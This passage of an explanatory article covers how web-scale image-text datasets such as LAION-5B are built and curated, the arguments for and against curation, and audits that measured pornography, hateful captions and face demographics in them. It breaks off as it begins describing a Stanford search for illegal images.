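# Curated and raw web-scale image-text data: effects on bias and safety, and what curation costs

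## How image-text datasets are made and what models learn from them

Image-text datasets are large collections of pictures with accompanying text. Developers use them to train models that connect vision with language, such as models that match a photograph to a written label or generate a picture from a description. The largest collections hold billions of examples, almost all from the public web, where people posted them for other purposes. These examples include pornographic, abusive and racist material. They also reproduce common patterns in how pictures show people, such as which jobs appear with men and which with women.

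Researchers disagree about how much careful selection of image-text data improves the fairness and safety of models, compared with training on raw web data. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use "curation" to mean very different things, such as deleting badly captioned photographs, removing violent ones, balancing the number of men and women, and commissioning new pictures.

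### Image-text pairs and Common Crawl

These datasets consist of image-text pairs, each made up of one picture and the words that go with it. For example, an online costume shop might post a photograph of a young woman in a nurse's uniform spattered with stage blood, with the description "Zombie nurse Halloween costume, women's, size M" attached in the page's code.

The description is alt-text, a field in the image tag of a web page. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) explains that browsers show alt-text when a picture fails to load, screen readers speak it aloud for people who cannot see the picture, and search engines use it to index the page. Most web datasets use it as the caption because it already exists and is free. Its quality varies a great deal, and some site owners fill the field with keywords to climb the search rankings. Other free sources of captions have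 similar problems. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that many "titles" in a public set of 100 million photographs were automatic file names. Only about 15 million of the photographs had a title or description in natural English.

Many dataset builders start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its organisation has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. In 2022, a snapshot held around 3 billion pages. Even this archive reflects some choices, because its crawler follows the instructions that site owners leave in robots.txt files. A dataset built on alt-text also misses every picture that has none.

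### What a contrastive model learns

A contrastive model learns to place a picture near its own caption and away from other captions. Later models followed the approach of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because the text people write next to pictures varies so much. They switched to the easier task of matching each picture in a batch to its caption.

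CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. After both vectors are scaled to length one, their dot product is their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the two point in similar directions. A batch of N pairs allows N² combinations of picture and caption, of which N are right and N² − N are wrong. Training raises the similarity of the right combinations and lowers that of the wrong ones. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared over a billion combinations.

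Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the standard objective, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, in this form (with N for the batch size):

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of picture i and $y_i$ is the vector of its caption. The left fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for picture i, out of all the captions in the batch. The right fraction is the probability it assigns to the correct picture for caption i, out of all the pictures. The model also learns the number t, which controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

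This example shows the arithmetic for a batch of three image-caption pairs. One is the costume photograph with its caption. The other two use captions from the samples in the datasheet to *LAION-5B*, "Peugeot 308 2013 sedan" and "Europe, Italy". The first goes with a photograph of a car, and the second with a photograph of a street in Rome that has cars along the kerb. These two pairings and the similarities below are invented, and t is 10.

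| Picture | "Zombie nurse Halloween costume…" | "Peugeot 308 2013 sedan" | "Europe, Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in costume | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Car | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Street in Rome | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For the costume, the right caption gets a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e¹), or 0.79. The car's caption gets 0.67. For the street, the car-related and place-related captions tie, so the right one gets only 0.47. The same calculation down the columns instead of across the rows gives 0.84, 0.67 and 0.42. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these six probabilities, about 0.47. A model that gave every pair the same score would have a loss of log 3, about 1.10.

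The next training step would push the Rome photograph away from the Peugeot caption, even though the photograph has cars in it. The objective treats every caption in the batch except an image's own as wrong for that image, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call "noisy and imperfect". Their variant, SigLIP, makes the same assumption but scores each of the nine combinations as a separate yes-or-no question, so large batches require less computation.

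The formula also explains how models learn social bias. A model can lower its loss by using any feature of a picture that helps match it to its caption. If most web pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, then the apparent sex of the person is a useful clue, and the model learns to use it in the same way as it learns what a car looks like.

A trained contrastive model can classify pictures without any further examples. The user encodes each candidate label and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's vector. Researchers also use the similarity between a picture and its own caption, called the CLIP score, to measure how well the caption fits the picture. The score's accuracy is limited by the model that computes it, and it measures only fit, so a degrading picture with an accurate caption can score high.

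### What a text-to-image model learns

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, generates a picture from a written prompt. Its two main parts are a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and an image generator, which uses those vectors to turn random noise into a picture.

In Stable Diffusion and similar systems, the generator learns to remove noise from images. The training program adds a known amount of random noise to a real image and gives the generator the result along with the caption's vectors. The generator predicts the noise, and the program adjusts the generator to reduce the error. To produce a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of what it predicts to be noise, using the prompt's vectors at each step. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image and expands the result into pixels at the end. If the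 training captions that mention nurses mostly came with pictures of women, the generator will tend to produce a woman for the prompt "a nurse".

A text-to-image model's text encoder and generator can learn from different data. The first public versions of Stable Diffusion used the text encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs that it never published. Schuhmann and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion's developers trained the generator on portions of LAION-5B, including its English-language part and a set of images that a small model had selected as attractive. Someone who cleans the generator's data but keeps the same encoder has therefore cleaned only part of the data the model learned from.

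### LAION-5B, step by step

LAION is a non-profit research organisation that publishes open datasets. Its unpaid contributors assembled LAION-5B between September 2021 and January 2022 because the companies behind CLIP and its successors had kept their training data private. The dataset contains 5.85 billion image-text pairs: 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion with text too short or odd for a language detector to classify, often the names of products and places.

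1. Software read the metadata files of Common Crawl and extracted every image tag that had alt-text. This gave more than 50 billion candidates. A language detector sorted the texts.
2. Around 300 small rented machines downloaded the pictures, each getting through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes.
3. The team dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with oversized and possibly malicious files. It removed duplicates by comparing web addresses, so a picture posted at two addresses could stay in twice.
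4. A small version of CLIP scored every remaining pair. The team discarded English pairs with a CLIP score below 0.28. For all other pairs it used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26.
5. The team used CLIP vectors to look for illegal images and removed those it found. Auditors later showed that some had got through.
6. Classifiers gave each surviving pair a probability of being unsafe and a probability of carrying a watermark. The team published these scores and left the pairs in.

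The fourth step removed about 90% of the candidates. The announcement *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) states that the team chose the two thresholds by looking at test results. The thresholds are a judgement about when a caption fits its image, and another team could have set them differently. Schuhmann and colleagues also acknowledge that a dataset filtered with CLIP takes on CLIP's flaws and biases. The 400 million pairs that OpenAI privately selected to train CLIP therefore influenced which 5.85 billion pairs became public.

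The main safety tag comes from a classifier for pornographic and sexualised images, commonly labelled NSFW ("not safe for work"). At a cut-off of 0.5, it marks 2.9% of the English pairs, 3.3% of the pairs in other languages and 3% of the rest, or about 180 million pairs in total. The classifier was right on 96% of 3,000 hand-labelled test images, half of them safe. That figure does not transfer directly to the dataset, where safe images vastly outnumber unsafe ones. Wrongly marking even 1% of the safe images would produce more than 50 million false alarms. The team also ran a second tool, Q16, to find a wider range of troubling content, including weapons, violence and racism. According to the datasheet, Q16 can also flag Halloween costumes, zombies, films and games.

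LAION kept the tagged pairs so that researchers could study them and users could decide whether to include them. Schuhmann and colleagues warned against relying on the tags to get a truly safe subset, and recommended the dataset for academic research only. The costume photograph would probably have passed all six steps, because its caption fits and the stage blood might have led to a tag but not to removal.

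LAION distributes LAION-5B as a table. Each row has an image's web address, alt-text, dimensions, CLIP score and the two probabilities. The table doesn't include the images, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download them from the original sites, which takes about a week with ten machines. LAION claims no copyright in the images and doesn't guarantee that the links will keep working. If a site owner deletes an image, later users cannot download it, although existing copies remain. Two teams that train on LAION-5B a year apart therefore use slightly different data.

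### The four operations called curation

Quality filtering drops pairs that seem unlikely to improve a model's accuracy. LAION's CLIP thresholds and the five-character text rule are examples. Such a filter would keep the zombie nurse photograph because the caption describes it well, but would drop the same photograph if the shop had captioned it "IMG_4471" or "free shipping". Newer methods use other scores for the same purpose.

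Content filtering removes pairs because of what they show or say, however good the caption. A filter for gore could well remove the costume photograph, and so could a filter for sexualised images if the costume were skimpy. A stricter threshold removes more harmful pictures but also more harmless ones, and no threshold separates the two perfectly because the classifier makes mistakes.

Balancing changes how often groups, languages or associations appear, even though each individual image-text pair may be unobjectionable. If a dataset has far more women than men in nurse's uniforms, a developer could show the model pictures of female nurses less often, or pictures of male nurses more often, without deleting any. OpenAI used a simple kind of balancing for CLIP. Radford and colleagues searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and took at most 20,000 pairs for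 each, so that very common words would not crowd out rare ones. This procedure balanced topics but did not even out the numbers of men and women within a topic.

In purpose collection, the developer gathers, licenses or commissions images specifically for the dataset, usually with consent or known rights, instead of drawing on the web pool. A developer who wanted pictures of nurses could arrange to photograph some and decide beforehand how many should be men. ObjectNet, a dataset for testing vision models, consists of new photographs that paid online workers took in their own homes. It has tens of thousands of pictures, though, while contrastive models train on hundreds of millions or more.

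The first three operations all give each pair in the pool a weight, which determines how often the model sees it. Quality filters and content filters set the weight to 0 or 1, based on different scores. Balancing allows any weight, such as 0.5 or 3. Purpose collection changes the pool itself. Because the first three operations set the same weights, they interfere with one another. A gore filter that removes the costume photograph also removes a picture of a woman as a nurse, and if it removes many such pictures, it unintentionally changes the balance between the sexes.

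### From selected to raw

Dataset makers apply each of these operations to different degrees. Conceptual Captions is one of the more heavily selected datasets. Sharma and colleagues (2018, *Conceptual Captions*) started from billions of web pages and kept 3.3 million image-text pairs. They filtered images by shape, size and offensive content, filtered texts by grammar, sentiment and adult content, and required some overlap between the text and the objects that software recognised in the image. They also rewrote the captions. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) gives an example in which alt-text naming the singer Justin Timberlake, a festival and a date became "pop artist performs at the festival in a city".

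In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) loosened these rules to get a larger set from the same kind of source. They admitted longer and less grammatical texts and wider images, and stopped replacing places and dates with general terms. They still tested for overlap between text and picture, excluded images flagged by pornography detectors, and replaced people's names with a placeholder, which changed about a quarter of the captions. This produced 12.4 million pairs. Two raters judged that 76.6% of a sample of captions fit their pictures well, compared with 90.3% reported for the earlier set. The sample had only 100 captions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but some drop would be expected. But rare subjects became much more common. "Sumo" went from 1 appearance to 661, and "mangosteen" from none to 212.

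Google trained ALIGN on over one billion image-text pairs, collected by the Conceptual Captions procedure but without its complex filtering and rewriting (*Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning*). Google's WebLI has 10 billion pairs. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) built a version ten times that size, WebLI-100B, which they describe as raw. They applied no quality or language filter, but they used Google's own detection services to remove harmful images and personal information, and they also removed images that appear in common test sets.

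| Dataset | Pairs | Quality filtering | Content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual 12M | 12.4 million | Rules on image shape and grammar; text must overlap with recognised objects | Pornographic images removed; people's names replaced |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | Minimum CLIP score | Illegal images removed where found; other unsafe images tagged and kept |
| WebLI-100B | 100 billion | None | Harmful images and personal information removed |

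Which of the last two rows is the rawer dataset depends on the column. WebLI-100B is rawer in how well the text fits the images, but LAION-5B is rawer in harmful images, because LAION tagged them and Google deleted them. Beaumont calls LAION-5B both "uncurated" and "high-quality" in the same announcement, and both descriptions are fair if the first refers to content and the second to captions. Comparing a model trained on LAION-5B with one trained on WebLI-100B would not test curated against raw data, because the datasets differ in both kinds of filtering, in opposite directions, and also in size.

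Wang and colleagues made several datasets from one pool, which allows a cleaner comparison. One is the raw set, and another keeps 5 billion English pairs chosen with CLIP. In a third, they raised the share of each of seven languages, including Bengali, Maori and Swahili, from at most 0.267% to 1%. Comparing models trained on these datasets can separate the effect of quality filtering from the effect of language balancing.

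## The arguments for careful selection and for broad collection

Critics of raw web data usually make two claims together. The moral claim is that collecting people's pictures without permission wrongs them, whatever a model later does with the pictures. The causal claim is that abusive or lopsided data makes a model behave badly. Either claim can hold without the other. If a hospital's female nurses all agreed to pose for a dataset, the dataset would wrong none of them, but a model could still learn from it that nurses are women. A voyeur's photograph of a woman on a beach wrongs her even if training on it doesn't make the model behave any worse.

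### The moral claim

In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) make the moral case mainly against ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs that researchers have used to train and test vision models since 2009. Their standard is informed consent, which the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Helsinki declaration of 1964 helped establish in medical research. By their count, ImageNet and five other large datasets contain no pictures that the people shown had agreed to. They also reject the defence that many such photographs carry a Creative Commons licence, because the licence deals with copyright and doesn't establish that the person pictured consented.

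An image dataset can harm the people pictured in it even if no one trains a model on it. Using classifiers and then checking by hand, researchers found about sixty pornographic or voyeuristic pictures in ImageNet, including some taken up women's skirts. With face-matching search engines, they could identify people in the pictures, mostly women, among them teachers and professors. Anyone else could do the same and blackmail them. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) extends the argument to image-text pairs and adds that people who delete a picture from a website may assume it is gone while researchers and companies still hold copies.

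Most curation does little to address the lack of consent. Quality filtering ignores it, and balancing only changes how often images of people who never agreed appear in training. Content filtering removes some of the worst cases but can miss others, because a voyeur's photograph can look the same as a staged swimwear photograph. Only collecting images specifically for a dataset deals with consent directly. Prabhu and Birhane suggest replacing some pictures with new ones of consenting, paid people, but they warn that only rich institutions might be able to afford such datasets and that the people in them might mostly be poor.

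### The causal claim and documentation debt

Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, describe two kinds of bias that web data contains before anyone builds a dataset from it. Historical bias is real inequality that accurate data reflects, such as the lack of women presidents in many countries. Representational bias is a gap between the world and its digital record. Their example is the United Arab Emirates, where stigma discourages women from photographing their faces, so women are underrepresented in images. A larger crawl corrects neither problem, because it records the same inequality in more detail and leaves out the same people.

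Jo and Gebru describe taking whatever data is available as laissez-faire collection, and they recommend a more interventionist approach modelled on archives. An archive begins with a mission statement that defines what it will collect. At the Hoover Archives in California, committees decide the mission and the collecting policy. Professional staff then judge whether each collection is worth having and go through the items, discarding some for privacy reasons. For an image dataset, Jo and Gebru suggest the mission "collecting images of women in various occupations". A team with that mission would search for images of female surgeons and welders instead of relying on the images of nurses that the web supplies.

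Prabhu and Birhane quote the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who calls it a fantasy to feed a system "the world's beauty, ugliness, and cruelty" and expect it to reflect only the beauty. Birhane and colleagues describe a large model as a compressed version of its dataset. Older datasets each served one purpose, so the harm they did was mostly confined to it. Developers now train general models on web data and deploy them to millions of people, which spreads whatever the models absorbed. Birhane and colleagues audited LAION-400M, a smaller forerunner of LAION-5B, and found pornographic and racist material, but a dataset audit cannot measure how much of that material reaches a model's output.

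Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that developers incur documentation debt when a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Nobody can then understand the data well enough to fix its problems, and outsiders cannot hold the developers to account. The paper proposes that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much data as they can thoroughly document within that budget. It discusses language models, but the argument applies equally to image-text data.

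How strict this rule is depends on what "thoroughly" means. If a person has to look at every pair, the rule forbids web-scale data altogether. At one pair a second for eight hours every day, LAION-5B would take one person more than 550 years. If samples, statistics and a record of the collection process are enough, LAION-5B arguably passes, whereas outsiders can't check OpenAI's 400 million pairs because they are unpublished. Birhane and colleagues strongly criticize the contents of LAION-400M, but they credit its makers with letting outsiders study a kind of data that large companies don't share.

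Advocates of careful selection also argue that cleaning a dataset after its release is much harder than building it. LAION estimated that another billion image-text pairs would cost $5,000. ImageNet has fewer than 15 million pictures, but its makers took ten years to recommend removing 2,674 of its 2,832 categories of people. Other teams kept training on the old version.

### Quantity against noise

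Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced ALIGN in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, where they argue that quantity can make up for noise. Careful cleaning is expensive, which keeps datasets small, and small datasets limit large models. They therefore filtered the data with only simple rules, such as dropping any alt-text shared by more than ten images, and kept 1.8 billion English image-text pairs.

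To measure the trade-off, they trained the same model design separately on the 3 million cleaned pairs of Conceptual Captions and on random samples of their own data. They tested each version on matching photographs to human-written captions, matching captions to photographs, and finding another ImageNet picture with the same label.

| Training data | Finds a right caption for the picture | Finds the right picture for the caption | Nearest picture has the same label |
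|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million | 18.9% | 15.5% | 48.7% |
| ALIGN data, 3 million | 8.1% | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| ALIGN data, 6 million | 15.8% | 11.9% | 47.9% |
| ALIGN data, 12 million | 23.8% | 17.5% | 51.4% |

At equal size, ALIGN's noisy data gave far worse results than Conceptual Captions. With twice as many pairs, its results came close, and with four times as many, they were better on all three measures. ALIGN's full dataset has more than 500 times as many pairs as Conceptual Captions, so needing four times as much data is a minor drawback if accuracy is the goal.

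These tests measure only accuracy. Birhane and colleagues object to treating bad captions as "noise" that correct captions elsewhere will average out. It is reasonable to expect averaging to work for a caption like "IMG_4471", which doesn't push the model in any consistent direction. But if nine in ten web pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, a dataset a hundred times larger will have about the same proportion, so the extra data won't correct the association the model learns.

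Jia and colleagues argue against expensive quality filtering, but they don't claim that scale solves the problems of bias and safety. Their argument is compatible with content filtering and data balancing. They removed pornographic images, and they write that developers may need to balance the data to avoid reinforcing stereotypes.

Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) claim in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* that training on broad data makes models fairer. At Meta, they trained a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram images. They report that it was fairer, less biased and less harmful than models trained with human labels or on ImageNet. Their images came from 192 countries, while males aged 15 to 29 are the largest group in ImageNet, according to earlier research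 they cite.

This is weak evidence about image-text data. The model was trained on pictures alone, so its training data never paired the word "nurse" with a picture of a woman. Goyal and colleagues also report that some of the properties they found were far less present in smaller models trained on the same data, so the data alone cannot explain them. Instagram has its own rules against nudity, so the images were uncurated only in the sense that the researchers did almost no further selection.

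### Whose standards a filter applies

Another argument for broad collection is that every filter applies somebody's standards and excludes people who don't fit them. Bender and colleagues give the example of a large text dataset whose makers discarded every web page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex. The list included "twink", gay slang for a slim young man, so the filter also suppressed pages that LGBTQ people had written for one another.

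Quality filters look more neutral but can have similar effects. Birhane and colleagues gave CLIP a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The accurate caption, which described a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag, scored 0.28. The other, which called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit, scored 0.31. LAION-400M's threshold was 0.3, so its filter would have dropped the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, and it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

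In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) object to the common practice of keeping only English captions. In their experiments, this filtering hurt accuracy most on pictures from poorer households. They want models to recognise objects and customs from many places and income levels, and they distinguish this goal from reducing stereotypes. A model could recognise stoves from every country and still associate them with women.

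Advocates of selection accept part of this argument. Jo and Gebru concede that selective collection concentrates power in the people who select, but reply that several people working in a layered system still spread that power more widely than one engineer compiling a dataset alone. Bender and colleagues agree that crude filters silence minorities, but they deny that the raw web is a diverse alternative. A 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men, and other surveys put women and girls at between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Harassment also makes large sites less welcoming to many groups. Bender and colleagues would rather choose what to include, and seek out people the web leaves out, than collect everything and delete the bad parts.

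### Learning from harmful examples and correcting the model later

A model may also need training on harmful material to recognise it. A moderation tool built on a contrastive model, for example, has to distinguish a beating from a boxing match. LAION searched for illegal images using CLIP vectors, and Birhane and colleagues point to signs that CLIP's training data included pornography. If it did, filtering that data might have made CLIP worse at finding the images LAION wanted to remove. On this view, developers should train on broad data first and then correct the model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

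The argument for keeping harmful images in training data is stronger for contrastive models than for text-to-image models. A generator that learns what gore looks like also learns to generate it, and its developer can check the outputs with a separate classifier. Developers also cannot legally hold child sexual abuse material in most countries, whatever they plan to do with it. Birhane and colleagues also object on moral grounds, asking how many images of rape are acceptable so that a system can "understand" the world.

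Pouget and colleagues found some support for starting with broad data. Their models trained on worldwide data and then briefly on English-only data did well on both standard and culturally diverse tests, while models that started with English data still did worse on the diverse tests even after fine-tuning on worldwide data. However, these results concern missing knowledge, and the argument for later correction concerns unwanted knowledge. If gaps left by early training are hard to fill later, unwanted knowledge learned early may also be hard to remove.

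### Four premises that evidence can test

No experiment on a model can settle the moral claim. Someone who rejects it has to argue, for example, that posting a picture in public amounts to permission. The causal case for selection is open to evidence, because it depends on four premises:

1. Models reproduce the content and associations of their training data.
2. Later training does not undo this.
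3. Filters can find the harmful material.
4. The cost in accuracy, diversity and money is acceptable.

The clearest test of whether models reproduce their data is to train the same design twice, on datasets that differ only in the material in question. If removing sexual images from the data doesn't reduce how many the model generates, or balancing the numbers of male and female nurses doesn't reduce how often it matches "nurse" to women, that would count against the idea that models reproduce their data. Content and associations need separate tests, since a model might reproduce one and not the other. The amount removed also matters, because if a few thousand violent pictures are enough to teach a model what violence looks like, removing half of several million may change nothing.

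A corrected model that behaves as well as one trained on clean data from the start would be evidence against the premise that later training cannot fully correct a model. The test has to include prompts worded to get around the correction, because a model that behaves well on ordinary prompts might still have the unwanted ability. If the developer publishes the model, the correction also has to hold after other people train the model further.

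In a very large dataset, even a filter that catches most harmful material can miss a lot of it. If 3% of a billion images were unsafe and a filter caught 96% of them, 1.2 million unsafe images would remain. Researchers can test a filter by labelling random samples of what it kept and what it dropped. Many harmful pairs in the kept sample, or many harmless pictures of one group of people in the dropped sample, would be evidence against the premise that filters can find harmful material.

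Biased associations are harder to find because they only appear when someone counts across many image-text pairs. Counting gender associations requires labeling the people in the pictures as men or women. Prabhu and Birhane call classification by appearance scientifically flawed, though they used gender classifiers in their own audit. Bender and colleagues add that auditors have to know in advance which groups to look for, and that most audits they cite start from categories protected in the United States.

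The premise about cost depends on both measurements and a value judgement. It would be weaker if curation greatly reduced accuracy, removed whole groups from the data, or cost more than all but a few companies could afford, although Jo and Gebru suggest that institutions could share the expense through consortia, as libraries do. But measurements cannot show how much accuracy a given reduction in harm is worth. Birhane and colleagues argue that the people who build these systems benefit most, while marginalised people are harmed most when the systems fail, so the two groups may disagree about what is acceptable even if they accept the same figures.

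## What audits have found in web image-text datasets

An audit examines a dataset's contents without training a model on them. Auditors usually draw a sample, run software to detect a particular kind of content, and check some of the results by hand. The software makes mistakes, so an audit's figures depend on the software as well as the dataset.

### Pornography behind ordinary words in LAION-400M

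LAION released LAION-400M in 2021 with a search portal that used CLIP to find the images closest to any word a visitor typed. Visitors complained that harmless words brought up pornography. Birhane and colleagues tried words such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty", "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother"), "big" and "small", and found images that clearly came from pornographic websites. Some of the images showed rape.

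These results could have come from the search tool rather than the dataset. If CLIP had learned to link "Latina" with pornography, it would rank pornographic images first even if the dataset held few of them. The researchers therefore searched all 413,871,335 captions for three words that had brought up pornography: "desi" (a word for South Asian people), "nun" and "Latina". They counted how many of the matching pairs also had one of seven sexual terms, such as "porn", "xxxx" and "sex", in the caption or web address.

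| Word in the caption | Pairs | Pairs that also have a listed sexual term | Of those, tagged "NSFW" by LAION | Of those, tagged "unlikely" to be NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 | 9,327 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 | 1,623 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 | 4,013 |

LAION's own tags, which also came from CLIP, marked only 5% of these 25,201 pairs as NSFW and rated 59% as unlikely to be.

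The researchers acknowledge that the word list is a crude detector. It includes "hot" and "adult", and if it matched parts of words, "hot" would have caught every web address containing "photo". The list would also have missed pornographic images with neutral text. Both the percentages and the evidence that LAION's tags failed are therefore rough.

LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the dataset was NSFW, and the audit doesn't contradict this, because these 25,201 pairs make up only 0.006% of the dataset. But a contrastive model learns what "desi" means from the pairs that contain the word. If even a fifth of those are pornographic, the model can still learn to associate the word with pornography, however low the rate across the whole dataset. The audit lacks counts for comparison words such as "monk" or "European", so it is hard to know whether "nun" and "Latina" have higher NSFW rates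 than other words for people. Researchers have since labelled individual people in LAION-400M, which allows finer counts.

### Hateful captions and the Hate Content Rate

The 2021 audit also found harmless pictures with offensive captions. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) measured how common hateful captions were in LAION-400M and in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. They took 100,000 captions from each of the files that make up the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B. Pysentimiento, a language classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism, scored each caption from 0 to 1 on three measures: hateful speech, speech aimed at a specific person or group, and aggressive speech.

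The Hate Content Rate (HCR) is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold P. The researchers calculated it for each score separately and for all three together. The combined version is:

$$\text{HCR}(P)=100\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\max\{h_i,\,t_i,\,a_i\}>P\right)$$

Here N is the number of captions, and $h_i$, $t_i$ and $a_i$ are the hateful, targeted and aggressive scores of caption i. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the highest of the three scores is above P, and 0 otherwise.

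At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B, or about one caption in 336 and one in 291. These central estimates differ by about 15%. The reported rise of nearly 12% is more cautious because it compares the top of the 95% confidence interval for LAION-400M (0.304%) with the bottom of the interval for LAION-2B (0.341%). The rise is less than 0.05 percentage points, but because LAION-2B is also more than five times as large, the estimated number of such captions grows from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

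The rate of hateful content was higher in LAION-2B than in LAION-400M, and the researchers conclude that scale makes hateful content worse. However, size alone cannot change a rate, since a random tenth of a dataset has about the same rate as the whole. Each of LAION-2B's 128 files is far smaller than LAION-400M, yet their rates cluster around 0.344%. The rate must have risen because the added pairs differed from the earlier ones. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. LAION lowered its minimum CLIP score from 0.3 to 0.28, and it may have drawn more heavily on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl. A team could make both choices differently without changing the dataset's size.

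The exact rates depend heavily on the classifier, pysentimiento. It scored a political headline complaining about spending on illegal immigrants 0.90 for hatefulness, and a caption describing a sadomasochistic scene 0.97. Someone who doesn't consider one or both of these hate speech would get a lower rate. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable than the rates if the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes in both. The researchers recommend repeating the audit with other detectors.

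They also checked whether LAION's NSFW classifier would have removed the hateful captions. It scores only the picture, so a hateful caption on an ordinary photograph would pass, and the researchers found inoffensive pictures with captions about sexual violence. Among pictures that the classifier marked as unsafe, 6.25% had captions that scored above 0.5 for hatefulness, compared with 0.24% of the rest. Filtering by image therefore removes some hateful captions, but the classifier marks only about 3% of the English pairs, so more than half of the hateful captions probably belong to pictures that pass. The researchers recommend filtering the text as well as the image.

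### The faces in LAION-5B

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) counted the people in the pictures, which neither of these audits did. Their study, *Unmasking LAION-5B*, was presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They sampled just over a million web addresses from the English and multilingual parts of LAION-5B. Fewer than half still led to the right picture, which left 464,161 images. Software found 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels in these images. Two classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, estimated the age, gender and race of each face, and a third, Emo-AffectNet, labelled its expression.

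Both demographic classifiers labelled more faces as men than as women. The share labelled as men was 57% to 61% with FairFace, depending on the part of the dataset, and above 70% with DeepFace. Both labelled 50% to 60% of the faces White, and the largest age group was 20 to 39. Women were relatively more common below age 30 in FairFace's labels and below 40 in DeepFace's, and men were relatively more common above those ages.

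The multilingual part had slightly more racial diversity and more older people than the English part, but an even higher share of men. Keeping non-English captions, which Pouget and colleagues recommend so that models recognise more of the world, seems to do little to balance the demographics of the people pictured.

The study counts a group as overrepresented if it exceeds an equal share, which is about 16% for each of the six racial categories. A developer could reasonably use a different standard, such as each group's share of the world population. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues acknowledge that no single mix is best for every purpose.

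Ducher's Z measures how strongly two traits are associated. It is 0 if they are independent, 1 if they occur together as often as possible and −1 if they occur together as rarely as possible. Men and angry expressions had a score of 0.42. If 60% of the faces are men's, this means about 77% of the angry faces are men's. The association between women and happy expressions was weaker, at 0.19.

The classifiers introduce much more error than the sampling does. With this many faces, sampling error is at most about half a percentage point, but the two classifiers disagree by around ten points on the share of men. On its own test images, FairFace labels gender correctly 94% of the time but age group only 60%. It correctly labels the race of 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of others, so it is about four times as likely to mislabel a face that isn't White. If it mislabels many of those faces as White,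 the true share of White faces is lower than the study reports. DeepFace labels race correctly only 68% of the time on the same kind of test.

The two classifiers agree that men and White people are the largest groups, so those findings are probably right, although the classifiers could share a bias. The results on expressions are weaker because they all depend on Emo-AffectNet, which classified 66.4% of its test images correctly. If it tends to label men's neutral faces as angry, the study would find the same association even if the men in LAION-5B were no angrier than the women. Using two demographic classifiers doesn't correct for this. The study also leaves out captions, so it doesn't measure how often the word "nurse" appears with a woman's face.

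### How Stanford searched for illegal images

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is much harder to audit because researchers generally aren't allowed to search for it or keep it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for it in LAION-5B without viewing the images.

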